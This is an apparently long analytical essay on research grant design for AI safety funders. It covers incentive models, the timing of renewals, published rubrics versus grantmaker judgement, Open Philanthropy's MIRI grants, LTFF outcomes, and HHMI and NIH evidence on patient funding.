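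Measuring papers more accurately would help less than one might expect. If luck played no part in measured output, the best rate would rise from 0.14 to 0.25, but it would be 1 if there were also no groundwork to protect. If groundwork were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the best rate would be zero however accurately the funder measured papers.

The result changes if the two tasks help each other. Writing a paper may force a researcher to find the gaps in an argument, which makes the groundwork easier. If C₁₂ is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the best rate is 1, twice what it would be for papers alone. This may describe some interpretability teams, whose experiments can produce both publishable results and a better understanding of the model. It is less likely to describe a theorist who is still working out which questions to ask and has to stop to write something publishable.

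Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a worker can switch freely between tasks and the unmeasured one is essential. Their example is a builder renovating a home. The owner can easily tell whether the work finished on time, but not whether the builder was careful. Any bonus for speed would make the builder focus entirely on speed, so if a careless job is worthless, the owner should pay a fixed price.

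One way around the problem is to give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job with strong rewards, and the rest into another job with weaker rewards. A safety organisation could pay a contractor for each part of a benchmark and keep its theorists on a salary. But often only the person who proves a theorem understands it well enough to judge whether it matters, and then an employer can't split those two tasks.

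Another option is to restrict people's other activities. The harder someone's main work is to measure, the more an employer gains by ruling out distractions, because this encourages the main work without rewarding it directly. In the model, this is a good reason for some rules that grantees find bureaucratic, such as limits on outside jobs.

The evidence in the paper comes from business. In electronics firms, for example, how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives, who typically work on commission. This finding fits the model but doesn't show how large the effect is among scientists.

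### Trying a new method when failure ends the grant

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies the choice between using a familiar method (exploitation) and trying an untested one (exploration). People who explore often fail at first, but they learn something that can improve their later work.

A simplified version of his model shows how a renewal rule can affect a researcher's choice of method. The researcher has up to two years and wants as many successes as possible. A safe method has a 50% chance of success each year. A new method has a 35% chance of being sound, in which case it succeeds every year, and otherwise it never succeeds. Trying it for one year reveals whether it is sound.

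Suppose the funder guarantees both years. The researcher can try the new method and go back to the safe one if it fails, which gives (0.35 × 2) + (0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025 expected successes. Using the safe method twice gives 1.0, so trying the new method first is the better choice.

Now suppose the funder pays for the second year only after a success in the first. The new method gives 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 expected successes, because a researcher who fails doesn't get a second year to use the safe method. The safe method gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, so it becomes the better choice.

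| Chance that the new method is sound | Both years guaranteed: new method | Both years guaranteed: safe method | Second year only after success: new method | Second year only after success: safe method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 35% | 1.025 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The renewal rule only changes the researcher's choice if the new method's chance of being sound is between 1/3 and 3/8. Below 1/3, the method isn't worth trying even with guaranteed funding, and above 3/8, it is worth trying even if failure ends the grant. A longer guarantee makes riskier methods worth trying, because a discovery stays useful for longer. With five guaranteed years, the new method is worth trying if its chance of being sound is above 1/6.

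But the range is this narrow because a sound method in this example always succeeds in its first year, which is often untrue of long-horizon research. Suppose instead that a sound new method produces nothing in the first year and the equivalent of four successes in the second. If funding is guaranteed for both years, a new method with a 35% chance of being sound gives 1.4 expected successes, and it beats the safe method whenever that chance is above 25%. If funding for the second year depends on a first-year success, the researcher never reaches the year in which the new method produces results. The safe method would then be the better choice even if the new one were certain to be sound.

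In Manso's full model, the funder can't see which method the researcher uses, and the researcher may be tempted to do no work. To encourage exploration, the funder shouldn't reward a first-year success on its own, because the familiar method is more likely to produce one. The funder should reward researchers who succeed in both years or after an early failure.

Sometimes the funder should even pay for early failure. In Manso's numerical example, the familiar method succeeds 50% of the time, while the new one has a 30% chance of success in the first year and, if it succeeds, a 70% chance in the second. A researcher who tries the new method therefore has a 70% chance of failing in the first year, compared with 50% for the familiar method, and a 21% chance of succeeding in both years, compared with 25%. This makes an early failure better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried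 the new method. Someone who did no work would also fail, so the funder has to combine this payment with a reward for later success.

The funder also has to commit to these terms in advance. Manso finds that a series of one-year contracts is a more expensive way to encourage exploration, and that in some cases it can't work. The funder may even need to promise to keep funding the work after a failure, even if stopping would then be cheaper. Academic tenure is one such promise. A funder can instead rely on a reputation for standing by its grantees, but a new funder that makes one-year grants and hints at renewal doesn't have one yet.

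Manso also finds that exploration requires prompt feedback, because people need to know when to change course. In the original two-year example, a researcher who heard nothing after the first year would have to use the same method twice. The new method would then give 0.70 expected successes instead of 1.025, and the safe method would be better even with guaranteed funding. An annual review can therefore help researchers explore, as long as bad news leads to a new plan and doesn't automatically end the grant.

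### How well the models fit research

Researchers often care about their work for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people enjoy working up to some limit, so someone on a fixed salary still does useful work. Their argument for fixed pay depends on this assumption, because if researchers did no groundwork without a reward, paying for measurable results couldn't draw them away from it. The assumption seems reasonable for people who chose AI safety when they could have earned more elsewhere. But a mathematician on a fixed salary could enjoy spending years on elegant theorems that have nothing to do with safety.

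Motivation doesn't remove the pressure to play safe either. The researcher in the two-year example had no interest in money or leisure but still switched to the safe method when failure would end the grant. People who care a lot about their research have good reason to protect the funding that lets them continue it.

Reputation could give researchers a reason to do work that funders can't measure, if other experts notice careful groundwork and speak well of it. But reputation also depends on publications, which funders already reward, and alignment researchers disagree about whose work is good. A strong reputation may help most by making failure less dangerous. After a bad year, an established scientist can point to earlier successes that a newcomer doesn't have.

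Both models also limit what the funder can observe. Manso assumes that the funder sees only results, but he notes that a funder with some evidence of what the researcher did should use that too. The more reliable the evidence, the less the results should count. Many AI safety funders read research plans and talk to applicants. A grant officer who can see that someone made a serious attempt at a new method doesn't have to infer the attempt from its failure.

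However, funders can lose this information when they average reviewers' scores, as the Long-Term Future Fund does. *Choose Your Moments*, an experiment with biomedical researchers, reports that government science agencies typically also average scores, and that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones.

The best evidence on renewal comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, where expert panels judge proposals. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work and whether a grant produced extreme results, good or bad. On every measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the least risky tenth, by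 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

This suggests that expert review doesn't fully protect people who take risks. But the study doesn't show that scientists chose safer projects in response, and Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some of the penalty may be justified. They also had to infer how risky a grant was from the work it produced, so the penalty they measured may partly reflect the ordinary consequences of disappointing results.

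Some direct evidence suggests that tolerating failure helps. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation, and *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found a similar pattern among medical scientists. This makes the direction of the effects the models predict plausible for research, but the size of the effects in the worked examples depends entirely on the numbers chosen.

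### When short review is the better choice

Short review cycles work well when researchers use familiar methods. Manso finds that in this case a series of one-year contracts is as good as one long contract, and that the threat of ending the contract makes it cheaper to keep people working. A team that runs standard capability tests on each new model has little to explore, so its funder can reasonably ask for results every year.

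Making renewal depend on early results can also suit researchers who would never switch to a less risky method. A theorist who would rather leave the field than work on benchmarks, for example, won't change direction to get renewed. If early results are a good guide to how a project will turn out, stopping after a bad year frees money for someone else. If they aren't, the funder will end some good projects by mistake.

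The strongest reason for short review cycles is that some grantees may do little useful work. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) emphasise in *Designing Scientific Grants* that releasing grant money in stages is an effective way to get grantees to use it productively. In Manso's model, too, the threat of losing funding discourages people from doing nothing.

The two-year example shows that this problem would have to be common to matter much. When a grant ends early, the funder can give the second year's money to someone else, who can use the safe method and succeed half the time. A funder who insists on first-year success therefore still gets 1.0 expected successes per grant, even though everyone uses the safe method. Guaranteed funding gives only slightly more, 1.025.

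Now suppose that one grantee in 20 does nothing under either rule. Guaranteed funding wastes both years of that person's grant, so the average falls to 0.95 × 1.025, or 0.974. Short review wastes only the first year, so its average is (0.95 × 1.0) + (0.05 × 0.5), or 0.975, which is now slightly better.

For the slow method that produces nothing in its first year, however, guaranteed funding gives 1.4 expected successes from each grantee who works. Short review still gives 1.0, because every grantee chooses the safe method. Short review would be the better choice only if more than 44% of grantees did nothing.

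## Should a grant be judged by its results or by how the work is done?

Funders who consider research plans and expert opinion as well as early results have to decide how much weight to give each, and whether to tell applicants in writing. AI safety funders mostly leave the weighting to staff discretion, and at least one rejected applicant has argued at length that this is a mistake.

### The case for published criteria

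Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, LTFF and Macroscopic all declined to fund it, and it stopped work in 2025 because it couldn't pay its staff. Green-Lowe then published a long critique of how these funders choose grants, quoting their rejection letters. He had an obvious grievance, but he had also spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States.

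Green-Lowe argues that AI safety funders lack feedback on their grants, because the outcome they care about is a single catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. A funder that pays for malaria prevention, by contrast, can see whether fewer people fall ill where its grantees work, and can gradually learn which ways of choosing grants are best. Green-Lowe also looked up the staff of five large funders and found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Without feedback or outside training, he argues, grantmakers fall back on what appeals to them. Many of them used to be researchers, so research appeals to them more than lobbying.

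Green-Lowe wants funders to publish rubrics instead. In his homelessness competitions, a programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where the organisers couldn't count something, they described in detail what they were looking for, and independent judges scored it. The organisers then published the scores. Under his proposal, a grantmaker could override a score but would have to explain why in writing.

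Such a rubric would make funders decide in advance what matters most to them. Outsiders could criticise the weights, and applicants could work out whether to apply. Green-Lowe says that if he had known what his donors expected for the money, he would probably have turned down the work, which would have saved about $2 million. He estimates that about half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance spending, or at least $600,000 a year, would pay for staff to design and explain the rubrics.

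The letters he quotes support part of this. Open Philanthropy told him that it doubted the centre's "political aptitudes" but didn't explain how it had assessed them, and Longview said only that it had found more promising opportunities. Open Philanthropy does publish six considerations for its AI governance grants, such as an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but it gives them no weights. LTFF managers give each application a single score that isn't broken down into components. Applicants therefore learn little about why they failed. That isn't evidence that the decisions were wrong, because a funder can reason carefully in private, and Open Philanthropy had its grantmakers argue for their grants in internal documents.

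### The risk that grantees will game the criteria

The main objection is Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure brings rewards, people pursue the measure and it becomes a worse guide to the goal. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders scored lobbyists on their number of meetings in Congress, lobbyists might schedule hundreds of low-quality meetings with less relevant staff.

Green-Lowe replies that the funder can score the quality of the meetings too, and keep adding criteria until the scores roughly track the goal. Restaurant owners know in advance what is on a food inspector's checklist, and the easiest way to pass is to wash the dishes and throw out old food. When he assessed shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and checked that the beds were clean and large enough. A shelter that found a trick to raise both measures would have given more people somewhere decent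 to sleep. He thinks a five-page rubric is usually enough for a $1 million grant, because cheating on it wouldn't be worth the effort, but a $1 billion grant would need much more than a one-page checklist.

The case for inspection is convincing for shelters because an inspector can see most of what matters on the day of the visit. In basic research, a count of papers doesn't show whether the work bears on the safety of future AI systems, and no inspector can check that. A funder can add ten points for relevance to the rubric, but an expert will have to judge how many of them to award, and the experts disagree.

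That one line can also decide the result. Say a panel scores a polished agenda 9 out of 10 for execution and 1 out of 10 for relevance, and a rougher agenda 5 and 4. Excellent work on an irrelevant question is worth almost nothing, so it makes more sense to multiply the scores than to add them. The rougher agenda then wins by 20 to 9, whereas adding would put the polished one ahead by 10 to 9. But if another expert gave the rougher agenda 1 for relevance instead of 4, it would lose by 9 to 5, and nobody could show which expert was right.

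Green-Lowe wants rubrics because funders get so little feedback, but without feedback they can't tell whether a rubric's weights are any good. An AI safety funder's weights would be guesses. Writing them down still helps, because other people can criticise them, and a funder who asks every applicant the same questions will find it harder to go easy on friends. For theoretical work, a funder could ask whether applicants have named a result that would make them abandon the agenda, or whether they can state the best objection to it. Both questions concern how the work is done, and neither rewards quick findings. For basic research, then, his case for written criteria is stronger than his case for measurable ones.

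Some LTFF managers resisted the idea for other reasons. One had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms" averted per dollar, where a micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms. He later decided that such estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative guesses. Another manager said the fund deliberately included people with different principles, so it had no common criteria to publish. That diversity may protect unusual work, but each manager could still publish their own criteria, as Green-Lowe suggests.

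### What foreign aid projects suggest about judgement

Some of the best evidence for relying on judgement comes from foreign aid, where head offices often set targets for staff in distant countries. Honig's working paper *Navigation by Judgment* (2014), which became a book in 2018, analysed evaluations of more than 14,000 projects from nine international development organisations. It used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to examine whether and when projects did better if an organisation had more freedom from outside control. The book also contains eight paired case studies, according to a University of Oxford notice of a talk by Honig (*Navigation by judgment*).

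Devpolicy's *A new perspective on aid delivery*, a review of the book, reports that judgement helped most where the setting was least predictable. Staff in the field often know things that they can't easily put into a report, such as how a country's politics are changing. If head office rewards them for reaching fixed targets, they do more of the work those targets measure and less of other work. In an interview for Devex's *Why we should trust the implementers, not head office*, Honig called accountability based on misleading numbers "pyrrhic", because an agency can appear to be getting results when it isn't.

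Tight control suits other projects. Oxfam's *Book Review* suggests that agencies under close scrutiny from Congress could stick to bed nets, vaccinations and pouring concrete, which are easy to count. In *Thought Provokers*, Cochrane quotes Honig calling judgement a "second-best strategy", for use when it does less damage than the distortions that control causes. Honig accepts that staff with more freedom will make more mistakes, and he doesn't claim that judgement makes projects more successful as their settings become harder to predict.

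The evidence is weaker because the organisations evaluated their own projects, and an organisation that trusts its staff might also rate their work generously. That would explain why judgement helped more in unpredictable places only if evaluators made extra allowances for difficult settings. Management styles also weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the organisations could account for some of the pattern.

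The findings also leave open whose judgement AI safety funders should trust. The field staff in Honig's study know things first-hand that head office doesn't. Their nearest equivalent is the researcher, or perhaps a regrantor who knows the researcher's work well, rather than a grant officer with 200 applications to read. The study therefore supports letting grantees change their plans without asking permission. It gives less support to choosing grantees by instinct, which Green-Lowe objects to. A funder could accept both arguments by using published criteria to choose people and then giving them a lot of freedom.

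### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge a theoretical agenda by its outputs. MIRI was working on "agent foundations", a mathematical account of how a highly reliable artificial agent should reason. It submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing power to check.

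Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reviewed the papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI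 $500,000, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years.

MIRI had predicted that even if it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence, because a sound agenda would have received them nearly as often as an unsound one. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers, which may have been because he understood the work best or because he shared MIRI's taste in problems. Open Philanthropy recognised that it couldn't be sure, but it also had reasons for the grant that didn't depend on the papers. MIRI had been among the first to explain the alignment problem in detail, its unusual views added variety to a small field, and its staff had given a lot of time to the review.

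One new review then led to a larger grant. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety wrote very positively about logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it thought there was now a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

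A funder that averaged scores would hardly have reacted. If the 12 earlier reviewers had given the work 4 out of 10 on average and the new one had given it 9, the average would have risen to 4.4. A funder looking for rare successes has good reason to give one enthusiastic expert more weight than an average would. But the decision then depends heavily on which expert the funder happens to find.

Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, bringing the total for the four grants to $14.6 million. For both additions, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee's combined judgements had set the amount. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's support to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

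In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began looking for a new way to build AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would stay private unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them. Its director, Nate Soares, feared that some insights could help others build more powerful AI. He also reported that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, and he didn't want them to feel pressure to justify half-formed ideas to a wide audience. He accepted that donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the decision was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

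Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI has since made policy and communications a higher priority than research, and thinks the whole field, including MIRI, has made little progress relative to what is needed. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. The employee considered the earlier work on agent foundations a clear success.

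The 2016 reviewers' main doubt now looks fairly well founded, since deep learning has produced the most capable AI systems of the past decade. But they were judging agent foundations, and Soares called a different project a failure. Open Philanthropy relied on a review of logical induction when it renewed the grant in 2017, while the private project became MIRI's largest research effort over the next three years. MIRI was free to make this change because it had core funding. Open Philanthropy would have learned little about the new work from even a perfect assessment of the older papers, and because most of the new results were private, outsiders had few papers to assess. The public learned of the failure because MIRI's leaders admitted it, so a funder that judges grants by how the work is done should give some weight to how candid the grantee is.

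### Looking back at LTFF's small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes enough small grants for someone to count how many succeed. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) examined 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund had made them. LTFF's report on the larger round, *April 2019* (2019), listed 21 grantees and the reasons for funding them. Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, then compared what he found with the grant's purpose. He left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a possible conflict of interest.

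| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes also did, the figure would be 74%. Sempere describes a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants (41%) than to the share of grants that succeeded. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

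The unknown grants account for 36% of the money, more than any other group. Sempere initially took a lack of public information as a sign of failure. When he followed up some of these grants, he found that several recipients had done work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. A funder who cut off everyone with no visible output would have penalised these recipients for poor publicity.

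His categories also don't measure how much good each grant did. Under hits-based giving, one grant might be worth more than the other 22 together, but it would still count as one success. Robert Miles, for example, received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that its real value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which is hard to measure.

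Sempere found that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. This supports the common practice of looking at an applicant's track record. But that practice may favour people who can afford to work unpaid until they have one.

These results come from one person's quick search. Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private because he thought a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the verdict was wrong. As a result, other people can't check those ratings. He was surprised that neither LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review.

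### Resolution and conditions on capacity

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, agreed to give up to $160 million to Resolution. Resolution, formerly Sequent, works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, and plans to automate part of its research with AI. The grant is up to 320 times the size of MIRI's in 2016, and was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

The base grant is $108 million. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. The published conditions concern its capacity to do research, not what the research finds. Resolution's purpose also allows for bad news, since it wants either to make progress towards higher-confidence alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

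Conditions on capacity have clear advantages for slow research. Both sides can check them within a year or two. They keep money from piling up in an organisation that can't find good people, and they don't push theorists towards the quickest result. But an organisation that receives more money when it grows has a reason to lower its hiring standards or overstate its need for computers. The full terms may guard against this, though Resolution's announcement doesn't explain how Coefficient will define successful hiring.

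Meeting these conditions doesn't show whether the research is any good. Resolution could hire talented people, use all its computing power and spend years on a mistaken idea without breaching either condition. It may face pressure for results from elsewhere later, because it hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has demonstrated success.

### Changing course during a project

A funder can also judge the work continually and adjust the plan. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency, uses this approach, called active programme management, for high-risk energy technology. Programme directors, who are technical experts hired for a few years, choose projects and agree milestones with each team. They review progress every quarter and can revise the milestones, change the budget or schedule, or stop the project.

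Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the agency's internal records and found that directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea. As a result, the agency funded more uncertain and creative projects than it would have by ranking proposals by their average review scores. Goldstein and Kearney also found that directors used their power to extend, shrink or end projects already under way.

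This fits Manso's finding that prompt feedback helps people explore, as long as bad news can lead to a new plan. It also resembles what Open Philanthropy did in 2017, when it acted on one enthusiastic review. The ARPA-E records describe how directors behave, but they don't show that the same projects would have done worse under ordinary grants. The agency's methods also may not transfer easily to theory. A battery team can measure how much energy its battery stores, but an alignment theorist may have nothing comparable to report each quarter. The director would have to judge whether the theorist's questions were improving, and would need to understand the subject nearly as well as the theorist. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows a similar model, has already changed course in its AI safety work.

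Close attention takes a lot of expert time. If Coefficient's staff had spent 100 hours on each of its 226 AI safety grants in 2025, as one of their predecessors did on MIRI's agenda, they would have needed 22,600 hours, or about 13 people working 1,800 hours a year. Assuming each person costs $200,000, they would cost $2.6 million, less than 1% of the $400 million Coefficient gave. Coefficient could afford this, but it may be hard to find 13 people who can assess this work and would rather do that than their own research.

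### What each kind of evaluation can catch

Judging results and judging process leave a funder exposed to different mistakes.

| Problem | A funder judging results | A funder judging process |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Can't separate it from skill in one grant, but may be able to over many | Can credit a sensible attempt that failed, but may excuse any failure this way |
| Poor taste in problems | Will notice eventually, if someone can recognise useful work | Will miss it if the evaluators have the same taste |
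| Favouritism | Has some protection if an outsider measures the results | Can easily mistake a friend's reasoning for good reasoning |
| Drift from the original aim | Will notice a missed target, but may punish a sensible change of plan | Will notice through regular contact, but not from the original application |

The MIRI employee who called an unsuccessful research push the right bet may well be correct, but people can say the same about almost any failure. The claim is easier to test if the team wrote down its odds of success at the start, as Coefficient's grant investigators do.

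Poor taste is harder to catch because a funder tends to choose reviewers whose taste it already trusts. Reviewers from outside the field bring different assumptions, but they may lack the background to follow the work, as MIRI warned before its review. If the funder asks them to explain their scores, it can at least see whether they understood the question the researchers were trying to answer.

Written scores make favouritism easier to detect. If a fund supports 60% of applicants who know its staff but only 30% of strangers with the same scores, it should explain the difference. This test fails if evaluators also score their friends too highly, so someone who doesn't know the applicants should rescore a sample of the applications.

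Drift from the original plan is the easiest of these problems to check for without demanding results. Once a year, a funder can ask what a team is working on and why its plans have changed. A team that keeps its findings private can still answer confidentially. If the work no longer resembles what the reviewers assessed, the funder can commission a new review.

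## What do short grants and annual reports do to scientific research?

AI safety is too young to show how different kinds of grant affect research over decades, but medical science has a longer record. In the 1990s, two large American funders supported similar biologists on very different terms. Azoulay and colleagues used this difference to test Manso's prediction that scientists explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

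### Biologists on two kinds of funding

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, funds scientists rather than projects. It urges them to take risks and lets them move money to a new idea as soon as an old one fails. The R01, the most common NIH research grant, pays for a specific project, and applicants have to plan its experiments years ahead.

| | HHMI appointment | NIH R01 grant |
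|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Five years | Three to five years |
| If renewal fails | Two more years of support while the scientist looks for other money | Funding stops |
| What the scientist submits for renewal | Their five best papers and a short plan | A long list of accomplishments and a detailed proposal |
| Feedback | Detailed criticism from eminent scientists | A critique of the application, which varies in quality |

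HHMI was more lenient at a scientist's first review than at the second. It dropped 15.5% of the scientists in the study after their first term and 28% of the rest after their second, so about 61% got through both reviews. How much a scientist had published made no detectable difference at the first review but clearly mattered at the second.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI doesn't choose people at random, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a comparison group that was about as good. They used 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on other funders, especially the NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed by HHMI from publications, funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics, then gave more weight to prize-winners with higher chances. A prize-winner with an estimated 50% chance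 counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance.

Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any permanent difference in talent would cancel out. They excluded 49 scientists who had no good match, which left 69 from HHMI and 348 prize-winners. The table shows estimates of how much more the HHMI scientists published, using this method and two simpler ones.

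| Method | All papers | Top 5% by citations | Top 1% by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing output, without matching | 52% | 108% | 162% |
| Comparing changes in output, without matching | 20% | 34% | 44% |
| Comparing changes in output, with matching | 39% | 55% | 97% |

The difference is largest among the most-cited papers under all three methods, as one would expect if HHMI scientists were taking bigger risks. They also had more failures. Compared with the prize-winners, they published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their subjects also changed more than the prize-winners' did, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers.

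The two groups did about equally well for roughly three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who compared the two schemes after three years would have seen no advantage from the more patient funding.

### Was it the patience?

HHMI may simply have chosen better scientists. Before their appointments, its scientists averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize-winners. Matching should correct for some of this, but the statistical model explained only about 16% of the variation in whom HHMI appointed. The blog Nintil, in a critique of the study, argues that HHMI's judges learned things from interviews and research plans that publication records don't show. It compares the prize-winners to fund managers picked for a few good years. Some of the prize-winners were probably lucky, and their results would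 have declined no matter who funded them.

The extra failures count against this explanation, because better scientists should fail less often. But the judges may have spotted adventurous people who would have explored new subjects anyway, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The study's headline figure is a 97% increase in top papers, but the estimate without matching is less than half as large. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the higher figure because HHMI scientists were already doing unusually well just before their appointments, which can distort the simpler comparison. But the sample included only 69 HHMI scientists, so the margin of error on the higher figure runs from roughly 23% to 215%.

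HHMI also gave its scientists more money. Nintil puts its support at about $1 million a year, while an average R01 in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs. Per dollar, the HHMI scientists published no more papers than the others. Prestige seems to matter less. If other scientists cited HHMI's appointees more because of their new status, the appointees' earlier papers should also have gained citations, but they gained only a few.

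Even if the whole effect is real, other funders might struggle to copy it. HHMI takes only exceptional scientists, and its feedback takes up the time of other exceptional scientists. Azoulay told MIT News that the paper doesn't conclude that the NIH should become HHMI. An early version of the study also included 92 scientists with MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to especially promising projects and which can last up to ten years. HHMI's scientists had about as many papers in the top 5% as this group, and 50% more in the top 1%. Compared with the prize-winners, they had twice as many papers in the top 5% and three times as many in the top 1%.

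The difference in length between the two schemes has also shrunk. Azoulay and colleagues called three years typical for an R01, but they drew on several decades of grants. Nintil reports that fewer than 10% of R01s now run for three years or less.

The NIH's Pioneer Award helps separate the effect of a grant's length from the effects of other factors. It lasts five years, like a typical R01 today, but provides more money and doesn't tie the scientist to a detailed project. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 awards from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts rated the Pioneers' best papers well above those of similar scientists with R01s and only slightly below those of HHMI's scientists. If five-year awards can do nearly as well as HHMI's, a grant's length may matter less than freedom, money or the choice of scientists.

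The money spent on Pioneer Awards would have produced about twice as many papers through ordinary grants. The evaluators also found that about 80% of applicants who didn't win did at least some of the research they had proposed, and 24% did all of it, using other grants or no funding. A funder who credits its grants with everything its grantees achieve will therefore overestimate what the money added.

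The HHMI study is fairly good evidence that giving excellent scientists a generous package of money, freedom, feedback and patience changes what they do, but weak evidence that extending a grant from two years to four would do so on its own.

### What professors say they would do with a longer grant

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effect of grant length with a survey. They emailed about 132,000 professors at about 150 American universities and analysed 4,175 replies. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five: taking on riskier projects, working faster, moving into less familiar subjects, expanding current projects, or making their work more accurate.

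Doubling the length of a grant reduced the share of professors who chose to work faster by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36%. It had no clear effect on risk-taking overall, but it increased interest in riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. Larger grants made professors somewhat more interested in expanding their current projects. Neither the size nor the length of a grant affected their interest in accuracy.

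These effects are small, and funders rarely double the length of a grant. Myers and Tham calculate that realistic changes in grant length of 15–30% would alter the share of researchers choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

Tenure may matter because a university will judge junior professors on a few years' publications, even if their grant lasts longer. This fits the HHMI results, since HHMI typically appointed people who had tenure or were about to get it.

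*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes contrary evidence from Europe, a study by Veugelers and colleagues that compared successful and unsuccessful applicants to the European Research Council. Winning a grant made early-career scientists more likely to do risky research but had no such effect on senior ones. Both findings could be true, because the studies examined different questions. A first large grant may let a young scientist attempt something risky, while adding two years to that grant may not make them any bolder.

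Myers and Tham also asked professors to trade money for time. Each saw a shorter grant and stated how much money a longer one would need to provide to be equally attractive. The answers fit a simple formula, in which A is the amount and D the number of years:

value = A^0.767 × D^0.233

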